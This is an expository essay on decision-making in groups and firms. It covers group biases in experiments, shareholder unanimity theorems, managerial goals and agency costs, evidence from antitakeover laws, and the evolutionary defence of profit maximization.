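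The Linda problem produces a similar result. People read about an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student, then decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Conversable Economist reports that 85% of individuals got this wrong in early research, and that groups of two or three made fewer mistakes.

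### Inconsistencies that nobody can prove wrong

Groups do less well when no member can prove to the others that they are making a mistake. Suppose someone prefers €30 for certain to an 80% chance of €40. According to expected utility theory, she should also prefer a 25% chance of €30 to a 20% chance of €40, because both chances of winning have been divided by four. But many people choose the certain €30 in the first pair and the 20% chance of €40 in the second, which is one version of the Allais paradox. A group member who points out the inconsistency may not persuade anyone, because the others can reply that they like certainty.

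Charness and Sutter report that neither John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling in 1999 nor Bettina Rockenbach and colleagues in 2007 found a difference in how closely groups and individuals followed expected utility theory. But Rockenbach's teams earned more on average than individuals while taking less risk.

Baillon and colleagues found that groups did worse than individuals on this version of the paradox. Students in the unanimity sessions switched from safe to risky in 45% of their first individual choices, while their groups switched 59% of the time. Simulated majority votes switched 63% of the time, so voting alone can explain the increase.

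Suppose one member of a group of three always chooses the safer option, another always chooses the riskier one, and the third switches from the safer option in the first pair to the riskier one in the second. The group will switch too, by a two-to-one vote each time. It is inconsistent although most of its members aren't, as in the case of the three judges. If 30% of people always choose the safer option, 30% always choose the riskier one and 40% switch, then randomly chosen groups of three that vote by majority will switch 57% of the time.

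### Are committees slow?

Alan Blinder, an economist who had been vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, came away thinking that committees were slow to change their minds. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One*, tested this on 100 students, most of them from Princeton, in groups of five. A computer showed an imaginary urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At some point in the first ten draws, 70% of the balls became red or 70% became blue, and the players had to say which. They could draw as many as 40 balls first, but in each round they scored

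40 + 60 (if right) − the number of draws between the change and the guess

The groups were right 89.3% of the time and the individuals 84.3%, so groups made about a third fewer errors. The groups' average score was 86.8, compared with 83.7 for individuals. Groups waited 6.6 draws after the change and individuals waited 6.4, which is not a significant difference. Requiring groups to be unanimous instead of deciding by majority also made no real difference.

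In a second experiment, students who had taken an economics course set interest rates for a simulated economy. Groups again beat individuals, by almost the same margin, and were no slower. In the published version, *Are two heads better than one* (2005), Blinder and Morgan add that the results don't fit the idea that a group simply follows its average, median or best player.

The groups didn't wait for more evidence than individuals did before deciding. Blinder and Morgan didn't measure minutes, but the students in Rotterdam took about 28 minutes for a session with group decisions and 21 minutes for one without. Even if a committee of five takes no longer than one person, it uses five times as many working hours. If five people each watched their own urn and then voted, they would be right about 97% of the time, provided each was right 84.3% of the time and their errors were independent.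 The comparison isn't quite fair, because they would see five times as many balls, but a central bank that can give its experts separate evidence might prefer such a vote to a meeting.

### How groups strengthen what most members already think

In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed experiments on many kinds of bias and found no general pattern. They concluded that whether groups are more biased than individuals depends on the size of the group, the kind of bias, the members' initial judgments and, above all, how the group reaches its decision.

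If a group adopts the view that most members held at the start, it strengthens that view. Suppose a panel of 11 people decides by majority whether to convict, and each person is 10 percentage points more likely to vote to convict after hearing something irrelevant, such as the victim's race. In a close case, where each member's chance of voting to convict rises from 50% to 60%, the panel's chance of convicting rises from 50% to 75%, so the panel is much more biased than its members. In a clear case, where each member's chance rises from 80% to 90%, the panel's chance rises only from 99% to almost 100%. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) describes a similar prediction from Kerr and his coauthors' theory that juries should be less biased than jurors only in relatively extreme cases.

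Discussion can also change the members' own views. In 1961, James Stoner asked people to advise someone choosing between a hard problem with a large reward and several easy ones with small rewards. Groups recommended the hard problem more often than individuals did. Later researchers found that groups sometimes become more cautious instead. Members who already lean one way tend to lean further that way after talking, which psychologists call group polarization. This may happen because they mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour, or because each wants to look like a good member of the group.

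Members also tend to talk about what they all know already. Suppose three managers are hiring, and all of them know the same three good things about Ann. There are six good things to know about Beth, but each manager knows a different two. Everyone starts out preferring Ann, and unless the managers mention what only they know, they will hire Ann. Collins describes an experiment of this kind, by Garold Stasser and William Titus, in *Group decision making*. Groups chose the best candidate for student president 83% of the time when every member had all the information, but rarely did when the facts in that candidate's favour were scattered among the members. This is a particular problem for organizations, which divide up information on purpose.

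Kugler and colleagues found two other biases to be stronger in groups, and these are also likely to matter at work. Groups were more willing than individuals to invest further in a failing project. Their preferences between two job candidates also shifted more than individuals' did when a third, clearly worse candidate was added. That shift is incoherent, because a stable ranking of two people shouldn't depend on whether a third applies.

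By contrast, groups are less prone than individuals to believe they knew the answer all along. They are also less overconfident, though 98% of the people in one experiment thought their group's judgments were more accurate than most other groups'.

According to the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, close-knit groups make bad decisions when their members avoid criticizing each other's ideas. Kugler and colleagues found little evidence for the theory, and experiments have rarely shown that the conditions Janis described lead to worse decisions.

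### Strangers for an hour

Most groups in these experiments are a few students who have just met and will work together for only an hour or so. They have no files, budgets or division of labour. Kugler and colleagues concentrate on groups whose members all earn the same from a decision, so most of the experiments they review leave out the conflicts that Cyert and March thought firms never settle. An engineer and a salesperson who want different things may not respond to a good argument the way students who all earn the same do.

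Small differences in procedure can also change the results. Kocher and Sutter studied a game in which an employer offers a wage and a worker then decides how hard to work. Groups acting as employers offered lower wages than individuals when their members talked by computer, but not when they met in person. Groups acting as workers chose to work harder than individuals only if they met in person. If the way members communicate can make this much difference, it is hard to predict how a reporting line or a promotion system would affect a group's decisions.

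Blinder and Morgan later tested one feature of real organizations, having a leader. Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated* describes their experiment, in which 200 undergraduates in groups of four or eight again set interest rates. Groups with a designated leader did no better than those without one, and Morgan suggested that a loosely led committee may be best. But a student who leads a group for an afternoon can't hire or train its members or decide what information reaches them, as a real manager often can.

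## Do a firm's owners agree on what it should maximize?

Students in most group experiments share their earnings, which gives them an obvious common goal. Shareholders also share a firm's profit, but they can disagree about its plans, which pay off in different years and carry different risks. An owner who needs money soon may dislike a plan that pays in ten years, a cautious one may dislike a risky plan, and one who expects a recession may dislike a new factory that the others want. Economists usually assume that shareholders want as much profit as possible, but managers told to maximize profit still wouldn't know which of these owners to please.

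### Borrowing against the future

The economist Irving Fisher showed in 1930 why differences in patience may not matter. In the earlier example, the impatient partner, with a discount factor of 0.5, wanted the firm to take $10 now, while the patient one, with a discount factor of 0.9, wanted it to wait a year for $14. Suppose each owns half the firm and can borrow or lend any amount at 10% interest.

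1. The $14 is worth 14/1.1, or about $12.73, today. This is more than $10, so waiting has the higher market value.
2. If the firm waits, the impatient partner will receive $7 in a year. She can borrow $6.36 against it today, which is better than her $5 share of the $10.
3. The patient partner will also receive $7. If the firm took the $10 instead, he could lend his $5 and have only $5.50 in a year.

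Both now want the firm to wait. If the interest rate were above 40%, both would want the $10. Their patience affects only how much they borrow or lend afterwards. *Fisher Separation Theorem* (1996) describes this as splitting one problem into two. The firm chooses the plan with the highest present value, and each owner then uses the capital market to get the money when they want it. A manager can choose that plan without knowing the owners' tastes.

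The interest rate does the same job for owners as a shadow price does for divisions. It also removes the partners' inconsistency over time, since they will still want to wait in year five if the rate hasn't changed.

This depends on everyone facing the same rate. If the impatient partner has to pay 50% on a loan, she can borrow only $4.67 against her $7, so she would rather have $5 now. Her partner, who can still lend at 10%, would rather wait.

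### Buying and selling risk

Under uncertainty, owners need a market for risks as well as for loans. Suppose a project costs $15 million and will pay $30 million next year if the oil price is high and $10 million if it is low. Investors can already spend $9 million on bonds that pay $10 million in either case, and $8 million on oil shares that pay $20 million if the price is high and nothing if it is low. Together, these investments cost $17 million and pay exactly what the project would, so the project is worth $2 million more than it costs.

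An owner who dislikes risk, or expects cheap oil, can sell oil shares to cancel out the risky part of the project and keep a safe gain. An owner who expects expensive oil can buy more. Both want the firm to go ahead. They have to agree on what the project would pay at each oil price, but not on how likely a high price is.

Ekern and Wilson (1974), in *On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets*, showed that owners will agree if the firm's decision doesn't change the set of return distributions available in the economy. Under this condition, called spanning, every plan has a market price, so owners don't need to rely on their own valuations. Ekern and Wilson showed that owners will also agree if they care only about the mean and variance of their returns. If such investors also agree on the probabilities and can trade freely enough, they all hold the same mix of risks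 in different amounts, and so put the same value on a little more of any risk.

Satterthwaite (1981) argues in *On the Scope of the Stockholder Unanimity Theorems* that whether spanning is realistic depends on the decision. If two investors put different values on a payment in some event, an entrepreneur can create a security that makes that payment, buy it from one and sell it to the other at a profit. Without transaction costs, this should continue until the differences disappear. But people can write such contracts only about events they will be able to observe. If no firm plans to try a new technology, nobody will find out whether it works, so no security can pay out based on the result. Satterthwaite therefore expected owners to agree on adding capacity for a successful product, but not on being the first to try a radically different technology, which can be among a firm's most important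 decisions.

### Owners who haven't finished trading

Ekern and Wilson's spanning result applies to people who own shares after trading has finished. In *A Note on Unanimity of Stockholders' Preferences among Alternative Production Plans* (1974), Radner extended it to those who own shares before trading starts. But Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1977 that his argument also holds only if market prices stay the same whatever the firm does.

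Suppose the oil project is so large that investors will pay less for other assets that do well when oil is expensive. An owner who planned to sell such assets will lose money, while one who planned to buy them will gain. The owners may therefore disagree about the project even if it raises the firm's value. If the firm can't affect prices, a higher value makes each owner richer without changing the price of anything else.

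Zierhut and Hara review fifty years of this research in *Shareholder Unanimity* (2025). They find that original owners agree, even without side payments, if prices don't respond to the firm's plans and other securities can replicate the payoff of any plan it might choose. The firm's own shares don't count toward this, because their payoff depends on the plan. Harry DeAngelo had described this stricter kind of spanning in *Competition and Unanimity* (1981).

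Prices are least likely to respond to a firm's decisions when the firm is small. Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, argued that if every firm is negligible compared with the economy, its owners will want it to maximize its market value. He added that they may still disagree about which plan would maximize it, especially if some plans have no market price. Zierhut and Hara think even Hart's result depends on strong assumptions, such as that each plan leads to only one set of market-clearing prices.

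### When the market can't price a plan

Suppose a firm is considering a $6 million project based on an untried battery, and there is no security that pays off if the battery works. One owner, Maria, thinks the project would be worth $10 million, while the other, Tom, thinks $4 million. Maria starts with 25% of the firm and buys shares from Tom until she has 75%.

Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that a firm should weight its owners' valuations by the shares they hold after trading. In 1979, Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed using the shares they held before. In millions of dollars, this gives:

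Drèze: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5

Grossman and Hart: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5

The firm should go ahead with the project under the first rule but not under the second. Both rules require that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. With her final share, Maria gains $3 million and Tom loses $0.5 million, so she could pay him to agree. With her original share, she gains only $1 million and he loses $1.5 million, so she could not.

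Neither rule is fully satisfactory. Like Hayne Leland before them, Grossman and Hart assumed that owners expect the market to value an unpriced plan as they do. Zierhut and Hara describe an example by Egbert and Hildegard Dierker in which these expectations are wrong, and all the original owners would be better off with a different plan and suitable side payments. In another example, Drèze's rule leads to a plan that could be changed to make everyone in the economy better off. Under either rule, there may also be no plan and set of prices that are consistent with each other.

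A real firm would also have to find out what its owners think. Maria could reverse the second result by claiming the project is worth $20 million, just as a division manager can exaggerate to get a bigger budget.

### An owner who is also a customer

Owners can disagree even when nothing is uncertain. Azar and Vives (2018) stress that Fisher's argument doesn't apply to firms with market power. One reason is that some owners may buy what the firm sells.

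Suppose a firm has no costs and sells 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Its profit is p(100 − p). Its customers value their purchases at (100 − p)²/2 more than they pay, which economists call consumer surplus. An owner who gets a share s of the profit and a share c of the consumer surplus wants the price that maximizes

s × p(100 − p) + c × (100 − p)²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives

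p = 100(s − c)/(2s − c)

as long as c is no larger than s. An owner who buys nothing wants a price of $50. An owner with 10% of the profit and 5% of the consumer surplus wants $33.30. At that price she gets about $222 in profit and $111 in surplus, or $333 in total, compared with $312.50 at a price of $50.

If another unit costs nothing to make, an owner whose share of the firm equals their share of its purchases wants a price of zero. Azar (2016), in *Portfolio Diversification, Market Power, and the Theory of the Firm*, attributes to Farrell (1985), in *Owner-Consumers and Efficiency*, the general result that if everyone owns a monopoly in proportion to how much they buy from it, they will want it to charge its marginal cost. But *Inequality and market concentration* (2019) points out that this requires owners to be alike as consumers. Real shareholdings are much more concentrated than spending,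 so most shares belong to people who care more about the profit than the price. Kelsey and Milne (2006), in *Imperfect Competition and Corporate Governance*, find the weaker but more plausible effect that a monopoly does less harm when some of the people who run it are also consumers.

Owners who buy nothing from the firm might still want lower prices if they care about its customers. Cutting the price from $50 to $33.30 costs this firm $278 in profit but makes its customers $972 better off. According to *What Do Shareholders Want?*, a study in *Management Science*, owners who value $10 of consumer welfare as much as $1 of profit should want a markup, as a percentage of the price, about 10% lower than the most profitable one.

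### Owners who hold the competitors

Most large investors own shares in many companies, including direct competitors. Suppose an airline could add flights that would raise its profit by $10 million and reduce a rival's by $15 million. A shareholder with 1% of the airline and none of its rival would gain $100,000, but one with 1% of both would lose $50,000 and would prefer the airline to compete less.

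In Azar's model, candidates for management compete for shareholders' votes, so they take the shareholders' other investments into account. If every shareholder owns the same slice of the whole market, the firms behave like a single firm. When profits are certain, these owners agree that the firms should maximize their combined profits, at customers' expense. When profits are uncertain, risk-averse owners generally still disagree about what the firms should do, and the firms act like a monopolist that maximizes a weighted average of the owners' utilities.

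It is unclear how much this happens. In 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed the data in 2022 and concluded that the link between common ownership and fares came from the airlines' market shares, not from who owned them. The theory also doesn't explain how an investor's wishes would reach the people who set fares.

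### Owners with moral aims

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money within the rules of society and let their owners decide which good causes to support. Hart and Zingales reply in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this works only if owners can undo a company's harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it.

In their example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 worth of pollution. If the owners could clean up the pollution for $40, they should take the larger profit and do so. If nobody can clean it up, an owner who gives the harm a weight of λ compared with her own money prefers the clean plan when

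100 > 150 − 60λ

This requires λ to be above 5/6, so she has to care almost as much about harm to strangers as about her own money.

The threshold is high because Hart and Zingales assume, debatably, that someone who owns 0.1% of the company feels responsible for only 0.1% of the pollution. If her vote decided the matter and she felt responsible for all of it, she would be giving up 5 cents to prevent $60 of harm, and a weight of about 1 in 1,200 would be enough. A company's policy could therefore depend on how its owners think about responsibility, even if they all care equally about pollution.

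There is some evidence that many investors care about sustainability. Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets reported in 2021 on a Dutch pension fund that gave its members a real vote on whether to press companies harder on sustainability. About two thirds of participants were in favour, including many who expected this to reduce their pensions. But people with strong views may have been more likely to vote.

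Owners who would vote for the clean plan may still sell the company to someone who will pollute. Suppose a bidder offers $120 for the clean company and says that anyone who refuses will get $110 if the bid succeeds. A small shareholder does better by selling, because she gets $120 instead of $110 if the bid succeeds and can buy her shares back at the old price of $100 if it fails. Nobody has the same incentive to buy a polluting company and clean it up, because they would pay $150 for a company that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift, though they note that American law and takeover defences now prevent most bids of this kind.

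They want companies to put major policy questions to a vote. They also concede that voting can fail to produce a coherent ranking, as Condorcet's cycle shows, and that profit may be the best available goal if owners' moral views differ enough. Owners would then accept profit because they can't agree on anything better.

### What settles the disagreement

Suppose three people each own a third of the firm with no costs, and want prices of $50, $33.30 and zero. If they vote by majority, $33.30 wins, because each owner likes a price less the further it moves in either direction from the one they want. If the first owner holds special shares carrying most of the votes, the price is $50. If the third owner holds them, the firm gives its product away. In each case the firm has a stable ranking of prices that can pass any test of coherence, but the ranking depends on the voting rule.

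The people who vote are also not always the owners who bear the consequences. Hart and Zingales report that institutions held 60% of public equity in the United States and households 27%, so fund managers cast many votes for investors they rarely consult. Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick found in 2022 that individual shareholders cast only about a third of their votes.

Shareholders never get to vote on some questions. In 1951, an American court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these votes, later allowed proposals on major policy issues. But in February 2025 its staff made such proposals easier to exclude, and in November they announced that they would stop giving an opinion on most exclusions until autumn 2026.

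An owner who expects to lose a vote can sell, which changes who votes. In *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (2023), Doron Levit and two co-authors model investors who trade before a vote. If investors expect a proposal to pass, its supporters buy shares from its opponents and approve it. If they expect it to fail, its opponents buy shares and reject it. The same original owners can therefore end up with either policy. Easier trading can make owners worse off overall, because people with extreme views replace moderates. The share price can rise even when the owners' welfare falls, so a price increase after a vote doesn't prove that the owners chose well.

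Boards limit what owners can choose by deciding what to offer them. Suppose a company is worth $100 million on its own and $150 million to a buyer. If only the managers can negotiate, they can propose a sale for just over $100 million, and the owners have no reason to refuse. *Shareholder Rights and the Bargaining Structure in Control Transactions* (2024) concludes that scattered owners who can only vote and ask a court to value their shares get none of the gain from a sale, even when several buyers compete.

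The law also rules out some objectives, though fewer than managers sometimes claim. A shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that its directors should consider how the company's conduct affected its diversified shareholders' other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware judge Travis Laster dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the dismissal unsurprising but expresses concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on whether a board may choose to consider such effects.

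When Martin Shkreli's company raised the price of the drug Daraprim fiftyfold, he said Delaware law required him to maximize his shareholders' financial return. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, since he could have defended a lower price as protecting the company's reputation. Courts rarely overrule business decisions unless directors have enriched themselves or openly refused to pursue value, so a board can usually choose among several views of what the owners want.

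## Whose goals does a firm pursue when managers decide?

A board that can defend almost any policy as good for shareholders can also approve policies that mainly suit the company's managers. An owner with 0.01% of the company has little reason to object. If she spent $10,000 to find out that managers were wasting $10 million, and got them to stop, her share of the savings would be $1,000.

### Who controls large companies?

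In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that most owners of large American companies were in this position. Means's *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931) had sorted the 200 largest companies by who controlled them. The 1932 book classified 44% of the 200 as controlled by managers, and these companies held 58% of the group's combined wealth.

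Later research found more large shareholders than this suggests. *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States* (Holderness, 2009) found that 96% of a representative sample of American public companies had blockholders, or shareholders with large stakes. On average, a company's blockholders together owned 39% of its shares. Becht and DeLong, in *Why Has There Been So Little Block Holding in America?*, had described the United States as having unusually few blockholders. Company size may explain part of the disagreement, since a representative sample contains many companies much smaller than the giants Berle and Means studied.

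A large shareholder can watch managers more closely, but usually doesn't run the company. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan 2003) cites a sample of large public firms in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their company. So Berle and Means exaggerated how scattered owners are, but they were right that managers own little of the companies they run.

### What managers might maximize

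William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers maximize sales, as long as profit is high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a firm can sell q units at a price of 100 − q dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Then

profit = (80 − q)q

revenue = (100 − q)q

Profit peaks at $1,600, when the firm sells 40 units. Revenue peaks at 50 units, where profit is $1,500. If shareholders insist on a profit of $1,550, the managers will sell as much as they can while still earning it, which is 40 + √50, or about 47.1 units.

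A $30 rent increase could distinguish this firm from a profit maximizer. A profit maximizer would still sell 40 units, because the rent is the same whatever it sells. Baumol's managers would have to cut sales to about 44.5 units to restore profit to $1,550. A rise in demand is less informative, since it would lead both firms to sell more.

Robin Marris suggested in 1964 that managers want their firm to grow because running a larger firm brings more pay and prestige. But if they keep investing in projects that earn less than shareholders could earn elsewhere, the share price falls so low that somebody may buy the company and dismiss them. In the same year, Oliver Williamson argued that managers value staff, perks and money they can spend as they like. He later thought the M-form would limit such spending.

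All three kinds of firm can be fully coherent. Baumol's managers rank plans by revenue whenever profit is high enough. At 47.1 units, they give up $2.41 of profit for the last dollar of revenue, and if they ran fifty product lines, they would do best to trade profit for revenue at the same rate in every line. The choices of a firm that earns less than it could may therefore still fit one stable ranking, that of its managers rather than its owners.

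A firm's choices become incoherent when managers with different aims control different decisions. Suppose the firm sells in two identical towns, each with the demand and costs above. One town's manager wants profit and sells 40 units, while the other's wants revenue and sells 50. Together they earn $3,100 of profit on $4,900 of revenue. If both sold 45 units, the firm would earn $3,150 on $4,950, which is more of both. The first manager refused to give up even a few cents of profit for another dollar of revenue, while the second gave up many dollars of profit for the last dollar of revenue.

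The same loss can occur in a single town if one manager runs the firm's business there this year and the other runs it next year. Each manager is consistent while in charge, but over the two years the firm gets less profit and less revenue than it could have.

### Who pays for the jet?

Michael Jensen and William Meckling worked out in 1976 who bears the cost when managers and owners want different things. A founder who owns all of her company won't use its money to buy a $1 million jet that is worth only $400,000 to her. After she sells 70% of the shares, the jet costs her only $300,000, so she buys it. But investors who expect this will pay $700,000 less for their shares. She then bears the whole cost, and would be $600,000 better off if she could convince investors beforehand that she wouldn't buy the jet.

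She may therefore agree to an audit or a contract that stops her from buying the jet. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend on binding themselves, and the loss that remains. An audit that costs $100,000 and prevents the purchase reduces agency costs from $600,000 to $100,000. But some departures from the owners' interests are too expensive to prevent. If the audit cost $700,000, everyone would do better to put up with the jet.

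The argument works best for a founder who is selling shares. A manager who joins the company ten years later never has to persuade anyone to buy her stake, so the other shareholders bear most of the cost of her jet.

### Paying for what can be measured

Owners can also pay managers for good results, but only for results that someone can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why this can backfire when a job has several parts. Imagine a plant manager who divides 50 hours a week between production, which is easy to measure, and maintenance, which isn't. If she spends x hours on production and y on maintenance, the company gains

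100√x + 100√y

On a fixed salary, she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she follows instructions and spends 25 hours a week each on production and maintenance. The company gains 1,000. If it adds even a small bonus for production, she will spend all 50 hours on production, and the gain will fall to about 707. The bonus may make her work longer, but she would have to spend 100 hours a week on production to bring the gain back to 1,000.

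Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even if production can be measured perfectly. This is true only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without being rewarded for each part of it. If the manager would do nothing without a bonus, the company is better off paying one and accepting a badly maintained plant. Another solution is to give production and maintenance to different people and pay a bonus only for production, which is easier to measure.

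Quarterly earnings are much easier to measure than the value of research. In a 2005 study, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives what they would do to meet an earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if this sacrificed some value, and 78% would give up some value to make earnings smoother from one quarter to the next.

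If executives act on these answers, a firm could approve a research project in January and turn down an identical one in March because it is about to miss its target. Those decisions make sense for a manager who cares a lot about the target, though they may look incoherent to someone ranking the projects by value. Turning down the second project may even benefit current shareholders if the share price would otherwise fall. The survey can't settle this, and what executives say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do. Stephen Terry reported in 2023 that research spending grows more slowly at firms that just meet analysts' forecasts, as we would expect if some of them were cutting research to meet those forecasts.

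### When managers have less to fear

In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them. In the 1980s, many American states passed business combination laws, which made a bidder wait several years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the board had agreed in advance. If the threat of takeover had kept managers from pursuing their own goals, their behaviour after the laws passed should show what those goals were.

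Bertrand and Mullainathan studied manufacturing plants over the period 1976 to 1995. A company is subject to the law of the state where it is registered, which is often not where it operates. This let the researchers compare two plants in New York, one owned by a company registered in Delaware, which passed such a law in 1988, and the other by a company registered in California, which didn't. Both plants faced much the same local economy.

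Managers protected by the laws paid production workers about 1% more and white-collar workers about 4% more. The chance that a firm would close or sell a plant in a given year fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of about 9%. But the chance of opening or buying one also fell, by about 2 points, and firms did not grow overall. Return on capital dropped by 0.8 points. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager is less interested in building an empire than in having a quiet life, without the trouble of closing old plants or starting new ones.

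This counts against Marris more clearly than against Williamson. Employment in head offices and similar support sites rose by 8 to 11%, as Williamson's theory predicts. Bertrand and Mullainathan call this the only active empire building they found, but the office data didn't let them control for local conditions.

Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, used the same laws but found that protected firms made 27% more acquisitions, with two thirds of the extra ones in new industries. These firms also held 13% more cash, and their share prices became less volatile. Their share prices fell by an average of 1.2% when they announced acquisitions, so investors apparently thought the purchases were a bad idea. Shareholders can reduce risk more cheaply by owning several companies, but managers have only one job, which gives them a reason to make the firm itself safer.

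The extra diversifying acquisitions came from firms with a lot of debt or little cash flow, which were closer to financial trouble, and from firms whose managers owned more of the shares. A larger stake makes managers pay for more of the jet, but it also gives them more to lose if the firm fails. At firms with little debt or small managerial stakes, profitability tended to fall after the laws passed, as the quiet-life theory predicts. A manager with the same goals throughout could therefore do too little in good years and buy unrelated companies in bad ones.

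### Did the laws matter?

Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, give good reasons to doubt this evidence. Earlier takeover laws in 38 states were very strict until the Supreme Court in effect struck them down in 1982. Many firms therefore had strong protection for much of the period that previous studies treated as unprotected. Karpoff and Wittry also re-examined seven outcomes that previous studies had linked to the business combination laws. After they accounted for other laws, court decisions and firms' own defences, the link was no longer statistically significant for four outcomes.

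Lawyers have a more basic objection, which is that the laws added almost nothing because the poison pill already protected managers. A pill lets every shareholder except the bidder acquire new shares on terms that make a takeover ruinously expensive. Delaware's highest court approved the device in 1985, and a board can usually adopt one within a day. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, reanalysed the evidence with newer methods for laws that take effect at different times and found little sign of a consistent effect. Karpoff and Wittry reply that using a pill has drawbacks for managers, so a law could still help them.

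Researchers have also used these laws so often that some of their findings must be flukes. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022) counted 114 tested outcomes, of which 73 appeared significant. Of these, 28 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The antitakeover laws may also have helped some firms and harmed others. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that performance fell only in industries with little competition. Fich, Harford and Yore (2024), in *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms*, estimated that investors valued an extra dollar held by a company at 62 cents on average without a law and about 24 cents more with one. Under the laws, that value fell by 26 to 30 cents in firms that faced little competition. It rose in firms with a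 major business customer, perhaps because the customer could trust that no raider would take over and break the firm's promises.

Studies that don't depend on these laws also support the idea that managers play it safe. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied firms that faced possible lawsuits after scientists linked chemicals used in their workplaces to cancer. The firms, especially those with weak finances, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang found that firms became about 8% less risky after an accounting change led them to weaken their chief executives' pay incentives. The evidence for the quiet life depends more on the takeover laws, so it is the less secure of the two findings.

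### Does a new boss bring new goals?

In a 2003 study, Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 top managers who moved between large American firms. Managers who borrowed heavily or bought many companies at one firm tended to do the same at the next. Adding the managers' identities to a statistical model of firms' return on assets raised the share of variation it explained from 72% to 77%. This suggests that a firm's policy depends partly on who is in charge.

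But a board that wants the firm to expand may hire a manager known for buying companies, in which case the firm's aim changed before the manager arrived. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in 2013 by studying chief executives who left because they died, fell ill or reached retirement age. Their firms' policies changed no more after these departures than at other times. They also questioned whether the usual statistical test can distinguish a manager's style from chance.

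This result suggests that much of what looks like a manager's personal style is the board's choice, and that a board that chooses well can keep a firm's aims stable beyond any one manager's tenure. It doesn't prove that all managers are alike, because a board that is happy with its policy will probably replace a retiring chief executive with someone similar.

Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire reported in 2022 that within five years of a manager with a business degree taking over, wages fell by about 6% in American firms and 3% in Danish ones, compared with similar firms. They found no sign that sales, productivity or investment rose. When foreign demand increased profits, only managers without business degrees shared the gains with workers. The two groups of managers seem to have differed more in their goals than in their skill, although boards may have hired some of those with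 business degrees to hold down pay.

Differences between factories in the same firm are harder to attribute to its chief executive. For *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed about 35,000 American factories on practices such as how they set targets and reward staff. About 40% of the variation in these practices was between factories in the same firm. This isn't evidence of conflicting aims, because two factories can use different methods to pursue the same goal. But if one factory rewards output and another rewards safety, their managers will probably make different trade-offs between the two, even under the same chief executive.

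## Do firms behave like single maximizers?

Economists usually model a firm as a single person with a single goal, which is to maximize profit. A company whose factories run on different practices under one chief executive doesn't look much like that. The best-known defence of the model is that firms behave as if it were true, even though it is false as a description.

### Survival without foresight

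Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed dropping the assumption that firms maximize profit. Under uncertainty, any action can lead to many different profits, so telling a manager to maximize profit doesn't tell her what to do. But firms that keep losing money eventually close, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows which one it is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of them planned ahead.

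This argument supports predictions about whole industries. If fuel becomes more expensive, for example, firms that happen to use little of it are more likely to survive. Econlib's profile of Alchian goes further and describes the survivors as firms that came close to maximizing profits "by luck or by design". But Alchian only required survivors to make some profit, and a mediocre firm can do that for decades unless competition is so strong that every plan except the best loses money. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of maximization both claim his article as support.

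In 1953, Milton Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion, and Friedman thought businesspeople similarly act as if they had calculated the most profitable plan, because otherwise they would probably not stay in business for long. The comparison works best for decisions that, like billiard shots, are repeated often and give quick feedback. A billiard player sees within seconds where the ball went and has taken the same kind of shot thousands of times, while a company may build one steel mill in twenty years.

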